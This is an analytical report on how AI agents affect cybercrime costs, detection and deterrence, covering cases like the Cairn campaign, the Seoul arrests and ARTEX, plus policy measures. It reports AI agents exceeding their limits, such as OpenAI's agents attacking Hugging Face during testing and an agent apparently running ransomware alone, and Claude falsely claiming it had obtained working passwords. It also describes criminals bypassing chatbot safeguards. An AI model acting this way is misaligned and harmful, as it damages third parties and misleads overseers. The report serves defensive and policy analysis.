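AI removed the most labour from bulk fraud, in which each page or victim brings in very little. Forum users generated blogs to collect advertising money, wrote e-books in an afternoon, ran social media bots and kept up romance scams with more people at once. But their income fell too. Google's AI summaries took visitors away from the blogs, and some romance scammers complained that lonely people now talked to chatbots instead. AI reduced both the labour cost c and the gain g in the break-even calculation, so these schemes didn't become much more profitable.

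Safeguards on the main chatbots also kept c from falling as far as it might have. After late 2024, forum users complained that ways round them were hard to find and stopped working within days or a week. Many turned to downloadable models, whose safeguards can't be updated against them, but found these slower and much less useful. The researchers conclude that safeguards make misuse difficult enough to hold it back on a large scale, but won't stop a determined attacker.

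Hughes and colleagues then extended the data to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. Forum users had adopted Claude in large numbers from January, again mostly for general programming. Novices still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. A new kind of post became common, from people who had finished software with AI but couldn't find a way to make money from it.

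Agents had begun to take over some of the boring maintenance work that drives people out of cybercrime. But the researchers found no market on these forums for agents that run booters, manage botnets or cash out.

Forum users also increasingly worried about losing their lawful software jobs to AI. The researchers suggest that layoffs could push skilled programmers into fraud and hacking. AI could therefore lower c even for someone who never uses it in an attack, by reducing the lawful wages that an attacker gives up.

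### What the forums can't show

Much of the study's conclusion rests on what does not appear on the forums. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI gave hackers a large advantage, someone would be selling it there, as people have done with earlier tools. This inference is reasonable for tricks that anybody can copy, but weaker for an attacker with a private method, who loses money by sharing it and may attract the police by boasting.

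The study's main limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that anyone can join these forums, so the posts reveal little about invite-only groups, large gangs or people who talk only in private, and the study leaves out state hackers. The fear view is about the restraint of these high-capability actors. Forum users may also have moved to Telegram and Discord.

The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* summarised the message to industry as "don't panic yet". That was fair for the period the researchers studied, but their data stop on 10 July 2026, and the largest criminal cases in which agents did most of the work began in late August and September.

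### More than 100 companies for about $5,000

Cairn is a program that coordinates AI agents. The operator gives it a starting point, such as a website, and a goal, such as gaining control of the site. The agents post each discovery to a shared board, use everything on the board to decide what to try next, and repeat the process. The operator can add hints but doesn't have to.

In September 2026 the security firm Gambit reported that criminals attacking online marketplaces had used Cairn and similar tools. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, then looked for the tools' control panels, using search engines that index machines connected to the internet. Most required a password, but *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes more than 20 Cairn panels that were open to anyone and probably belonged to criminals. They listed the targets, the weaknesses the agents had found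 and the passwords they had stolen. One gave full access to the server where the attacker kept the stolen data.

Fourteen of the panels, with over 1,100 projects, seemed to belong to one Chinese-speaking operation that mainly attacked online shops. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026) attributes it to a single hacker who broke into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, and did "almost none of the work". Snorre sometimes refers to a group, so the number of people involved is uncertain.

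*Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the campaign began on 25 September and had targeted more than 1,200 websites by mid-October. About one attempt in twelve succeeded. Each success cost around $50, and Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) estimates that the whole campaign cost about $5,000.

That is the same $50 as in the invented example, but it probably leaves out the hacker's own time. Three weeks of full-time work at $50 an hour would add $6,000 and bring the cost to about $110 per break-in, still far below the $2,000 assumed for an attack by hand. The $50 also covers only gaining access. Snorre thinks the hacker aimed to keep a foothold in the shops' payment systems and make money from it later, so the campaign's income is unknown.

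### The arrests in Seoul

A Korean criminal case offers the clearest comparison between hacking by hand and hacking with an agent, because the same man did both. On 26 October 2026, police in Seoul announced that they had caught a group of seven who allegedly stole 8.2 million records. The group had attacked more than 90 organisations since September 2025 and demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 of them, according to the Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026).

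The fullest account of the police briefing is *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* (박, 2026), an article on the technology site ZDNet Korea. The alleged ringleader, aged 32, taught himself to hack and had no degree in computing. For most of the period he searched websites for weaknesses with ordinary scanning tools. In late August 2026 he began to rely on AI, combining a coding agent with ARTEX, a free Chinese program that uses AI to carry out test attacks. He attacked 60 of the roughly 90 victims with AI, in a little over 40 days.

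That leaves about 30 victims for the previous year, so the group's rate of break-ins rose about 18-fold. The comparison is rough, because data the ringleader had already stolen may have helped him, and he may not have been trying as hard in the earlier months. But it is difficult to think of another explanation for a change that large, especially as police were arresting his accomplices during the same months.

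The police concluded that AI lets people who aren't professional hackers carry out large attacks. Their suspect is a poor example, since he had spent three years from 2019 carrying out mock attacks for a security company. He fits the forum study better, because he was already skilled and AI made him much faster. An amateur did reportedly break into 14 companies in a case from June 2026, but the known cases are still better evidence that AI makes skilled attackers more effective than that it replaces skill.

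The attack rate rose 18-fold, but income did not rise to match. Only one victim paid, and it paid 300,000 won (about $230), or $2.50 for each organisation attacked. The average demand was about $7,200. If each break-in cost the group $50, as it did the Cairn hacker, and one victim in 90 paid, the group would have needed about $4,500 from that victim to cover its costs. That is less than the average demand but more than the payment it received.

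### How the main cases compare

Other operators have left less information. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal also used it to help decide which data to take and how much ransom to demand, sometimes more than $500,000.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had aimed the same agent at about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Hughes and colleagues note that the group used AI to run common hacking tools on a larger scale, not to invent new methods. They also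 cite a rebuttal that pointed to a high failure rate.

ARTEX turned up in more serious attacks than the ones in Seoul. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that intruders exposed the data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions. Investigators had found 33 internet addresses that the attackers used, but Lee (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, reported on 7 October that nobody had yet identified them.

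Microsoft says Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese government, used ARTEX against the software company ConnectWise and hundreds of other organisations. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that in several cases the group went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours.

The table lists these cases and JadePuffer, the ransomware attack that an AI agent seems to have run by itself. A dash means the accounts give no figure. The table leaves out the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents because nobody ordered it.

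| Case | Operator | Victims | Time or cost | How it came to light | Named? | Arrested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude extortion, August 2025 | A criminal of unclear skill | At least 17 organisations | – | Anthropic detected the misuse | No | None reported |
| Claude espionage, November 2025 | Skilled state group | About 30 targets, a few breached | 4–6 human decisions per campaign | Anthropic detected the misuse | Country only | None reported |
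| JadePuffer, July 2026 | Unknown | One known | Agent rewrote its exploit in 31 seconds | Security researchers studied the attack | No | None reported |
| Seoul group, to October 2026 | Former professional tester and six others | About 90, of which 60 with AI | 60 victims in just over 40 days | A victim complained | Age only | Seven |
| Korean banks, from September 2026 | Unknown | At least 7 institutions | – | Investigators found traces of ARTEX | No, as of 7 October | None reported |
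| Storm-0940, from September 2026 | Skilled state-aligned group | Hundreds targeted, most attempts failed | Under 3 hours in several cases | Microsoft investigated | Group only | None reported |
| Cairn, from September 2026 | Chinese speaker of unclear skill | More than 100 companies | About $50 per break-in | A researcher found open control panels | No | None reported |

### Carelessness, complaints and arrests

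Only the Cairn hacker was exposed by plain carelessness. Gambit recovered a server belonging to the criminals who attacked online marketplaces, which suggests a similar lapse. JadePuffer's faults, such as the bitcoin address it may have made up, cost its operator money but haven't identified anyone. The two groups that used Claude took a different risk, because the company that provides it could see their requests.

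So far these mistakes have led to exposure but no arrests. Snorre could read the hacker's instructions, targets and stolen passwords but didn't publish a name. The language, the repeated instructions and a preference for one hosting company linked 14 panels to each other but didn't identify a person behind them.

The only arrests in the table came from ordinary police work, which began before the ringleader used AI. One victim complained in June 2026. Police arrested five accomplices between July and September, and in early October a sixth, a person in their twenties who had passed on orders through Telegram. Records of the hacking led police to the ringleader, whom they arrested on 15 October. He lived where they could reach him, and although the AI agent had taken over much of the hacking, six people around him could still lead the police to him.

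Working faster let the group attack more victims, which made it more likely that at least one would report the crime. Fifteen of its roughly 90 victims did, or about one in six. If each victim decides independently at that rate, the chance that none reports the crime is 58% with three victims and below 1% with 30. Most reports lead nowhere, but an agent that attacks 60 organisations in 40 days gives the police many more places to start an investigation, and the victims are likely to describe the same methods.

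The Cairn hacker could have set a password on each panel in a minute without slowing the agents down. The hacker was therefore either inexperienced or didn't expect anyone to come looking, and neither fits well with a strong fear of identification. Other precautions do slow attackers down. They can avoid hosted models only by relying on downloadable ones, which forum users found slower and less capable, and they can reduce complaints by attacking fewer victims.

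The Seoul group's ringleader, by contrast, attacked almost indiscriminately once he adopted AI, while police were already arresting his accomplices. If he knew about those arrests, they didn't make him more cautious. Perhaps he thought he was likely to be caught anyway, so more attacks carried little extra risk. The formula for repeated attacks gives the same result, because S is limited however many victims there are. He could also have been trying to collect some money before the police arrived.

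### The attackers who are missing

The table includes only attackers who were noticed, so it can't show how careless AI-assisted attackers usually are. Suppose 200 criminals run Cairn panels and 20 forget to set a password. A researcher who searches for open panels will find the 20 careless ones and none of the other 180. Snorre found no obvious state operation among the open panels and assumes that state hackers know how to secure theirs.

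Each way of discovering attacks misses some of them. Anthropic can detect only attackers who use Claude. Microsoft sees mostly its own customers' systems. Police in Seoul learned of some 75 victims who hadn't reported anything, but only after catching the group. If the complaint in June had not led police to the group, those victims might never have been counted.

Arrests also take time. The Seoul group had allegedly been breaking into organisations for about ten months before police made their first arrest, and the two Claude cases are the only ones that came to light more than a year ago. A table made in 2028 will probably include more arrests, so comparing the autumn of 2026 with completed cases from earlier years would not show that AI has already made attackers harder to catch.

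News coverage also distorts the sample, because reporters and security companies give more attention to an attack if an AI agent took part. Hughes and colleagues warn that vendors have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. The table may therefore exaggerate how common attacks involving AI agents are, even though it misses the ones that went well for the attacker.

### The work that people still do

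Agents have taken over much of the work of choosing victims. A typical instruction on the Cairn hacker's panels described online shops in four countries, each with 200,000 to 1.5 million visits, and noted that software had already checked that they accepted orders. Snorre thinks an automated process wrote these tasks. Herley's argument that profitable victims are hard to find applies less to an attacker who can have a program check a thousand shops. But a shop with many visitors won't necessarily pay a ransom.

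Negotiation seems to need more human skill, or at least a reputation. AI can calculate a ransom from a victim's accounts, as Claude did in the August 2025 case. It is harder to persuade a victim that a stranger will publish its stolen data if it doesn't pay and delete the data if it does. Established gangs have spent years building a reputation for doing both. The Seoul group had no such reputation, and 37 of the 38 organisations it threatened paid nothing.

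Money laundering has changed least. The thieves who robbed Binance in October 2026 appear to have automated thousands of transactions, but they still needed exchanges and other firms willing to accept the money. Hughes and colleagues found no one on the forums selling agents for laundering. The Seoul group barely reached this step, and the Cairn hacker had apparently not reached it.

Someone also has to get round the controls companies use to block automated accounts. Since January 2026, forum users have increasingly discussed mobile phone farms, which are racks of real phones that make one person look like many, and services that route traffic through household internet connections. Criminals have to buy, rent and maintain these, so AI has increased the demand for some kinds of labour and equipment. The suppliers might also talk to the police.

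Breaking into a poorly defended website now takes little labour for someone with some skill, but turning that access into money is still difficult. If this continues, the number of break-ins should rise much faster than criminals' income. The chance of punishment, p, may also depend less on how attackers get in than on what they do afterwards, because negotiation and payment still require people to deal with one another.

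The balance could quickly shift again. The Cairn hacker was saving up access for later and could sell it to a ransomware gang that already knows how to negotiate and launder money. An agent that supplies break-ins at $50 each would then remove most of the remaining cost for the groups that, according to the fear view, should show restraint.

### What AI has done for skilled state hackers

Maschmeyer argues that AI does little to make strong attackers more effective, building on his earlier work about a trade-off in covert hacking. An operator who wants more speed, damage or control over the effects usually has to give up some of the other two. An AI agent that works quickly in an unfamiliar network may trip an alarm or break something by accident, and either could expose a spy who wants to stay hidden for a year.

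The 2026 evidence partly supports him. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the tool and describes them as speeding up their existing ways of working. Most of Storm-0940's attempts failed, and Microsoft publicly identified the group at most about seven weeks after its campaign began in September. By comparison, the intruders at Equifax in 2017 went unnoticed by the company for 76 days. Microsoft could also tell the six groups apart even though they used the same tool.

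But some of the results go beyond efficiency. Microsoft reported that Storm-0940 had gained lasting, high-level access to cloud systems at many organisations, and keeping access is part of what Maschmeyer means by effectiveness. The group also reached its targets partly through ConnectWise, a supplier that many of them trusted. *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (Greig, 2026) cites press reports that attackers had used the tool against the CIA and two other American intelligence bodies. If those reports are right, agents are already useful against targets that employ some of the best defenders.

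A high failure rate also matters less when each attempt takes little human labour. If nine out of ten attempts fail, a team of human hackers has wasted most of its year, but a team using agents has lost only a few hours and can go on to the next hundred organisations. Maschmeyer is probably right that agents are poor at the patient deception needed against one particular well-defended target, but a state that will settle for any ten defence suppliers out of several hundred doesn't need that skill.

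The state cases provide little evidence about whether fear of arrest deters attackers, because these groups had little reason to expect arrest even before AI. They are useful mainly for showing what agents can do for people who are already skilled, since an experienced criminal gang could use the same free program.

### Twice as many exploited flaws

Attacks are hard to count, but software flaws are a little easier. The French technology site Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

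The share of flaws that attackers exploited held steady at 1.4%, but the number about doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to 1,400 of 100,000 in 2026. The 2026 count still had six weeks to go.

If attackers had only enough skilled people to exploit about 700 flaws a year, a doubling of recorded flaws would have cut the exploited share to about 0.7%. It didn't, so attackers' capacity must have grown along with the supply of flaws. The obvious reason is that exploits now take less work to develop, and the model by Allodi, Massacci and Williams predicts that attackers will use more flaws when that happens. The count doesn't show whether newcomers did the extra work or the same gangs worked faster.

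Two weaknesses in the figures would make the true number for 2026 higher. VulnCheck can count only exploitation that someone has detected, and attackers have had less time to use a flaw recorded in October than one recorded in January. But companies now look harder for signs of exploitation, partly with AI, and may be noticing attacks they would have missed in 2025.

Doubling the number of exploited flaws also doesn't necessarily double the number of victims, because attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against 10,000. Comparitech's count of claimed ransomware attacks rose 61% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, less than the doubling in exploited flaws. During that year, the Seoul group was finding that few of its victims would pay.

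## What each answer implies for rules on AI misuse

If fear of being identified restrains capable attackers, governments should protect whatever makes identification likely, such as experienced investigators, cooperation between police forces and records that connect an attack to a person. If automation is reducing that fear, AI companies are well placed to restore it because they hold records that neither victims nor the police have. If attacks were limited mainly by the labour they required, the priority is to keep the strongest models away from attackers and make targets harder to break into.

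In the break-even calculation, better identification of attackers raises p, the chance of punishment. Restricting access to AI raises c, the cost of labour, and stronger defences lower g, the average gain. Most measures AI companies use affect more than one of these.

### Identity checks for cyber-capable models

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, published with the model GPT-5.3-Codex, announced a scheme that gives vetted users fuller access to a model's hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the company as shifting from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

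The scheme is now called Daybreak. According to OpenAI's help page, individuals must be at least 18 and need a paid plan, identity verification and a hardware security key, a small device that proves at login that its owner is present. The scheme isn't available in every region. Members of the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but need the higher tier, Daybreak Red, for fewer refusals from Astra. Organisations need separate approval to use the specialised GPT-6 Cyber.

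The hardware key matters because criminals buy stolen accounts. A commentary by the Global Initiative, which studies organised crime, describes dark-web markets for ChatGPT logins, where one seller claimed in early 2025 to have 20 million. An attacker who uses a stolen login leaves a record that points to an innocent customer. The key makes a stolen password useless on its own, although a thief who controls the customer's computer may still be able to use the account after the customer logs in.

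An identity check can't reveal what someone intends to do. The alleged ringleader in Seoul had spent three years carrying out mock attacks for a security company, so he might well have passed one. But he would then have known that the police had his name from the start.

Lawful users bear most of the burden. OpenAI admits that a technical fault in its verification process removed some Daybreak Blue users' access, and they had to reapply with no guarantee of approval. But the main objection is that the checks cover only the extra abilities. Anyone can still use the standard model, try to get round its safeguards, or download a different model.

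### Keeping logs and referring users to the police

AI companies can also look for signs of crime in what users type. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes OpenAI's procedure for threats of violence. Software flags a conversation for a human reviewer, who can report the user to the police if someone is in imminent danger.

In one Florida case, a 25-year-old former financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which in May 2026 gave the local sheriff two months of his messages. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), an officer who read them saw rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. Police also had screenshots of threats he had sent the woman directly. They arrested him that month, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felonies that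 carried up to 25 years in prison. He received eight years' probation.

The Florida arrest came within about three months of the couple's separation in March. In the Seoul case, the first arrest came about ten months after the attacks began. But the Florida man wrote down his intentions, could be traced through his account, and lived near both his intended victim and the police. A careful hacker abroad would leave less evidence and be harder to trace and arrest.

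The break-even calculation gives a rough estimate of the share of attacks a company would have to report to deter attackers. At the arrest and conviction rates assumed earlier, an attacker whom the company correctly names in a report has a 4.5% chance of being punished. The small attacker with an AI agent faces a 0.5% chance and breaks even at 0.59%, so reporting about 2% of such attacks would be enough to deter him, if the police would otherwise have missed them. If automation had already halved his risk to 0.25%, the company would have to report about 8%. The gang attacking a quiet victim faces a 2.5% chance and breaks even at 3%, so the company would have to report about 11% of those attacks.

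Those targets look achievable, but there is no public sign that companies are close to them. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison, and Bot Mutiny (2026) notes in *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* that the company didn't break the number down. The announcement was about violence, so possibly none of the referrals concerned hacking. By contrast, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, and it is much easier to recognise than a criminal's request for help with code.

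Police can also ask AI companies for the records. OpenAI received 309 government requests for user data in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in 209 of them, but in only one of the ten emergency requests. It received 794 in the first half of 2026. These requests help only when investigators already know which company to ask.

### The privacy objection

Monitoring affects everyone who uses a chatbot, and almost none of them are planning a crime. Suppose a service has ten million users, of whom 100 are planning something serious. If its software flags 90 of them and one in a thousand of the others, reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 10,000 innocent people to find the 90. The share of false alarms may be even higher for hacking, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

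Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article about the Florida case, adds that people who know a company may report them will censor themselves, including some who need help. Therapists face a similar conflict under *Tarasoff*, a California case that made them responsible for protecting people whom their patients threaten. Huxiu also points out that American law lets companies disclose data voluntarily in an emergency but sets no detailed standard, which leaves the decision to company policy.

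A secret monitoring system might catch criminals, but it can't deter people who don't know about it. Once the public knows, the system worries depressed teenagers and journalists researching extremism as well as would-be attackers.

Clear limits on referrals and logs would reduce the harm without removing much of the deterrence. Companies could publish the threshold for a referral, have an outsider audit a sample of decisions, and delete ordinary logs after a fixed period. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic referred two users to the police within six weeks without publishing a threshold for either. One had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive, so the company had an interest in the case it was judging. Publishing a threshold would show attackers roughly where the line is, but most would learn that anyway by watching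 which accounts the company closes.

Deleting logs weakens investigations. The attacks in Seoul went on for ten months before the first arrest, so a company that kept records for only 30 days would have lost most of the evidence. One compromise is to keep records longer only when an account has triggered a warning or a request concerns a restricted ability. Daybreak applies a similar principle. Customers whose agreements bar OpenAI from retaining their data must set up special safety processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber.

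### Bans and published threat reports

Closing an account is the most common response to misuse. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and people posing as law firms. One of the influence operations involved had tried to smear Japan's first female prime minister.

A ban does little to deter an attacker who loses only an account. Suppose the small attacker has to spend an extra $100 per attack on a new account. His break-even probability falls from 0.59% to 0.57%, still above the 0.5% chance of punishment, so he continues. If bans instead interrupt half of his attacks before they earn anything, his average gain falls from $3,000 to $1,500, his break-even probability drops to 0.29%, and he stops. How quickly a provider bans attackers therefore matters more than how many accounts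 it closes. In Anthropic's August 2025 extortion case, the criminal had stolen data from at least 17 organisations by the time the company reported the misuse.

Account bans also leave the person free. OpenAI had closed the account of the suspect in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, without telling the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologising to the community for that decision. AInauten's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* reports that staff had considered calling the police after the company's software flagged messages describing gun violence. Whether a call would have prevented the attack is unknown.

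Published reports mostly help other defenders. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), for example, describes scammers who approached American men in their forties in medical professions by replying to their social media posts about golf. A social media company can search for that pattern even if the scammers switch to another AI model. But criminals can also read the reports and learn what gave them away.

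It is less clear that these reports deter anyone. A report that ends with closed accounts and no arrests may persuade readers that losing an account is the worst that happens. ShinyHunters showed that some groups enjoy attention, so a company that names a group may give it the publicity it wants. Reports would probably frighten attackers more if companies also published what the police did afterwards, including which cases the police dropped.

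### Warnings and agent identifiers

In the honeypot experiments, an agent might read the warning banner and never tell its operator. Warnings from an AI company solve this problem by addressing the user directly. OpenAI's help page describes messages telling users that the company has limited their access, or sent their request to a weaker model, to reduce the risk of cyber abuse. Legitimate users see these messages too, including some approved for Daybreak. An operator who runs agents unattended may still miss the message, but would notice that the work had stopped.

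No published experiment shows whether such warnings change behaviour, though a company could easily run one. It could randomly show blocked users either a plain refusal or a refusal with a reminder that it keeps records and reports serious crimes, then count how many in each group try again or open another account. Vetterl's nonsense banner is the reason to include the plain refusal. If both groups return equally often, the reminder has added no deterrence.

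An agent identifier is a credential that links an AI agent to the person or company responsible for it. A website could turn away agents that don't have one. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses a proposal by Arbel, Salib and Goldstein to group all of one user's agents into an "algorithmic corporation", which could sign contracts, spend money and pay fines. The proposal would help because a person with money at stake can't copy themselves and disappear as an agent can.

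Krook objects that a user can abandon a punished identifier and get another. That is a serious problem if identifiers are free, but less so if each one requires a verified person or a deposit. The stronger objection is that attackers can avoid showing an identifier at all. Someone who breaks into a server through a software flaw never reaches the page that asks for a credential, and an agent can pretend to be an ordinary person using a browser. Identifiers work better against fraud, spam and careless agents, because these depend on services that can refuse them.

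Universal identifiers would also make every lawful user traceable. The agent-tracing method that Chocron and colleagues propose avoids this, because an investigator asks which account is behind an agent only after the agent has caused trouble. However, the method requires logs, which create a privacy problem of their own.

### Delayed release and stronger targets

A company can hold back a model, or release it first to selected defenders so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. Of the possible measures, the cost view most clearly supports this one. It also helps somewhat on the other views, because a delay gives investigators time to adapt.

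The delay helps companies that write software much more than those that use it. Murphy and Stone cite Google's figure that when its researchers reported previously unknown flaws, suppliers fixed 96.9% of them within the agreed deadline, usually 90 days. Writing fixes is therefore not the main bottleneck. Years before attackers breached Equifax in 2017 through a flaw for which it had not installed the fix, an audit had listed eight deficiencies in how the company installed fixes, with recommendations and deadlines. A few months' notice would not have helped Equifax, which had ignored its own deadlines.

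Some customers can't install a fix even if they want to. When researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in widely used encryption software in 2014, the software's developers corrected it easily. But the software was built into industrial controls and network equipment, whose owners had to wait for the manufacturer to produce and test an update. Some waited weeks, and others never got one because the manufacturer had closed.

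Hardening targets therefore means paying for dull work, such as listing all of a company's machines, replacing unsupported equipment and installing fixes within days. AI can help with the lists by analysing network traffic, which might have revealed Equifax's forgotten server. The main objection is cost. Murphy and Stone note that a company may rationally decide that security costs more than its expected losses from attacks, because customers and the public suffer much of the damage. They also worry that if many companies wait until after an attack to act, there won't be enough specialists to help them all. These problems are an argument for rules or subsidies that make firms act earlier, since fear of losses alone isn't enough.

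### When the model runs on the attacker's own machine

Attackers can run an open-weight model without a supplier that could check their identities, keep logs or close their accounts. The Global Initiative reports that criminals share ways to get around the safeguards of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, and that researchers who tested DeepSeek in early 2025 got past its safeguards every time. The table shows what remains of each measure when the attacker doesn't go through an AI company.

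| Measure | Main effect | Works on the attacker's own machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Raise p | No |
| Logs and referrals | Raise p | No, unless police seize the machine |
| Bans | Interrupt attacks | No |
| Threat reports | Help defenders recognise methods | Partly, if methods stay the same |
| Agent identifiers | Let websites refuse unknown agents | Only where a website demands one |
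| Warnings | Raise the attacker's estimate of p | No, apart from police advertisements |
| Delayed release | Keeps c high | Yes, until an equally good open model appears |
| Hardening targets | Lowers g | Yes |
| Tracing money and accomplices | Raises p | Yes |

This objection rules out relying only on AI companies, but their measures can still help. An attacker who avoids hosted models to escape the logs has to accept a slower and less capable tool, as forum users complained. The small attacker stops making a profit, on average, once his labour costs more than $500 an attack. Supervising a hosted model costs him $50 an attack. If a downloadable model needs more than ten times as much supervision, driving him away from hosted models is enough to make his attacks unprofitable. If it needs only twice as much, he can still profit and carries on.

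This advantage will shrink as open models improve. Governments could ask developers to withhold the weights of models with strong hacking abilities, but a rule in one country wouldn't bind developers elsewhere or affect models already on people's computers. It would also take those models away from researchers and small firms that can't afford hosted ones. Rules should therefore treat provider checks as useful now but likely to weaken, and governments should fund the measures in the table that don't depend on a provider.

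### What criminal law can add

Krook argues, mainly from British cases, that AI agents leave gaps in criminal law. Krook imagines agents that recruit people ("taskers") through online job platforms to do physical parts of a crime.

Existing law deals well with deliberate misuse. Someone who instructs an agent to commit a crime is liable, and the law treats an unwitting helper as an "innocent agent" and holds the person who set the crime in motion liable instead. In an old English case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she unknowingly gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband, not the wife, of murder.

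Krook considers whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the tasker would each be liable in five scenarios. Of the 20 outcomes, Krook counts one with clear liability, ten that depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine with no liability. The count exaggerates the gap in liability, because five of the outcomes concern the agent itself, which courts can't punish in any scenario, and a crime needs only one guilty person. In one scenario nobody can identify the user, and a new offence wouldn't help the police do so.

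The main gap in criminal liability arises when an agent goes beyond its instructions. If a user asks an agent to make money and it sets up a pyramid scheme, Krook concludes that the user intended no crime, the developer didn't foresee one, and the helpers may not have known. If the user ordered a crime and the agent committed a worse one of the same kind, Krook would hold the user liable for foreseeing that possibility, citing a 1985 decision. The UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* in 2016 and now treats foresight only as evidence of intent, so the gap is wider than Krook suggests.

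Krook proposes an offence of knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards. Prosecutors could then act on an attempt recorded in a company's logs without waiting for a victim to complain, which could raise p. But, as Krook acknowledges, researchers also bypass safeguards to find weaknesses. Requiring an intention to commit a crime would protect them, but the offence would then add little to existing laws on attempts and conspiracy.

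Krook also proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of a guilty mind, for users who take risks that are common knowledge. The proposal is modelled on the Animals Act 1971, which can make the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the harm it does. Under this rule, criminals couldn't excuse themselves by claiming that their agent misunderstood them. But the rule would also punish careful people for rare errors they couldn't have prevented, and a penalty deters only people who can do something to avoid it. A narrower rule could cover specific choices, such as giving an agent a payment card and no spending limit.

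Krook suggests holding developers strictly liable for harm to society as a whole, much as chemical plants are when they pollute rivers. But a careful developer could then be convicted for a flaw that no one knows how to remove, since people still find ways round safeguards after years of research. Civil law may be more flexible. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state is already claiming negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

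On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over harm that no user intended, the July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of the company's agents took part during testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 incidents and that the state seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the larger threat is probably the state's other demands,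 which include giving up profits and changing the company's practices. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Deterrence should work better here than against a hidden hacker, because the state knows whom to sue and the company has a great deal to lose.

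### Whether the lessons carry over to mass-casualty attacks

The break-even formula gives a very different result for someone planning to kill many people. Many such attackers don't expect to survive, so the threat of prison means almost nothing to them. As S approaches zero, the break-even probability rises past 100%, so even certain identification wouldn't stop them. Krook cites the soldier who used ChatGPT to plan an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He killed himself at the scene, so better attribution could not have deterred him.

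Publicity can also be part of the reward, as it was for ShinyHunters, and an attacker who wants to be remembered may want to be identified. In October 2026 OpenAI announced limits on what ChatGPT says about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out, including reconstructions and comparisons of scale. Bot Mutiny reports that the limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. They could reduce g for someone who wants fame and withhold practical detail, but they also restrict historians and people studying prevention. Much of the information is available elsewhere, both to these researchers and to attackers.

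Referrals are useful here because police can intervene before the attack. The Florida man's messages described killing his ex-girlfriend and then himself, so the threat of prison might have meant little to him, but the arrest stopped whatever he was going to do. Logs of this kind of misuse therefore have to lead to action within days, whereas logs of hacking can still be useful a year later.

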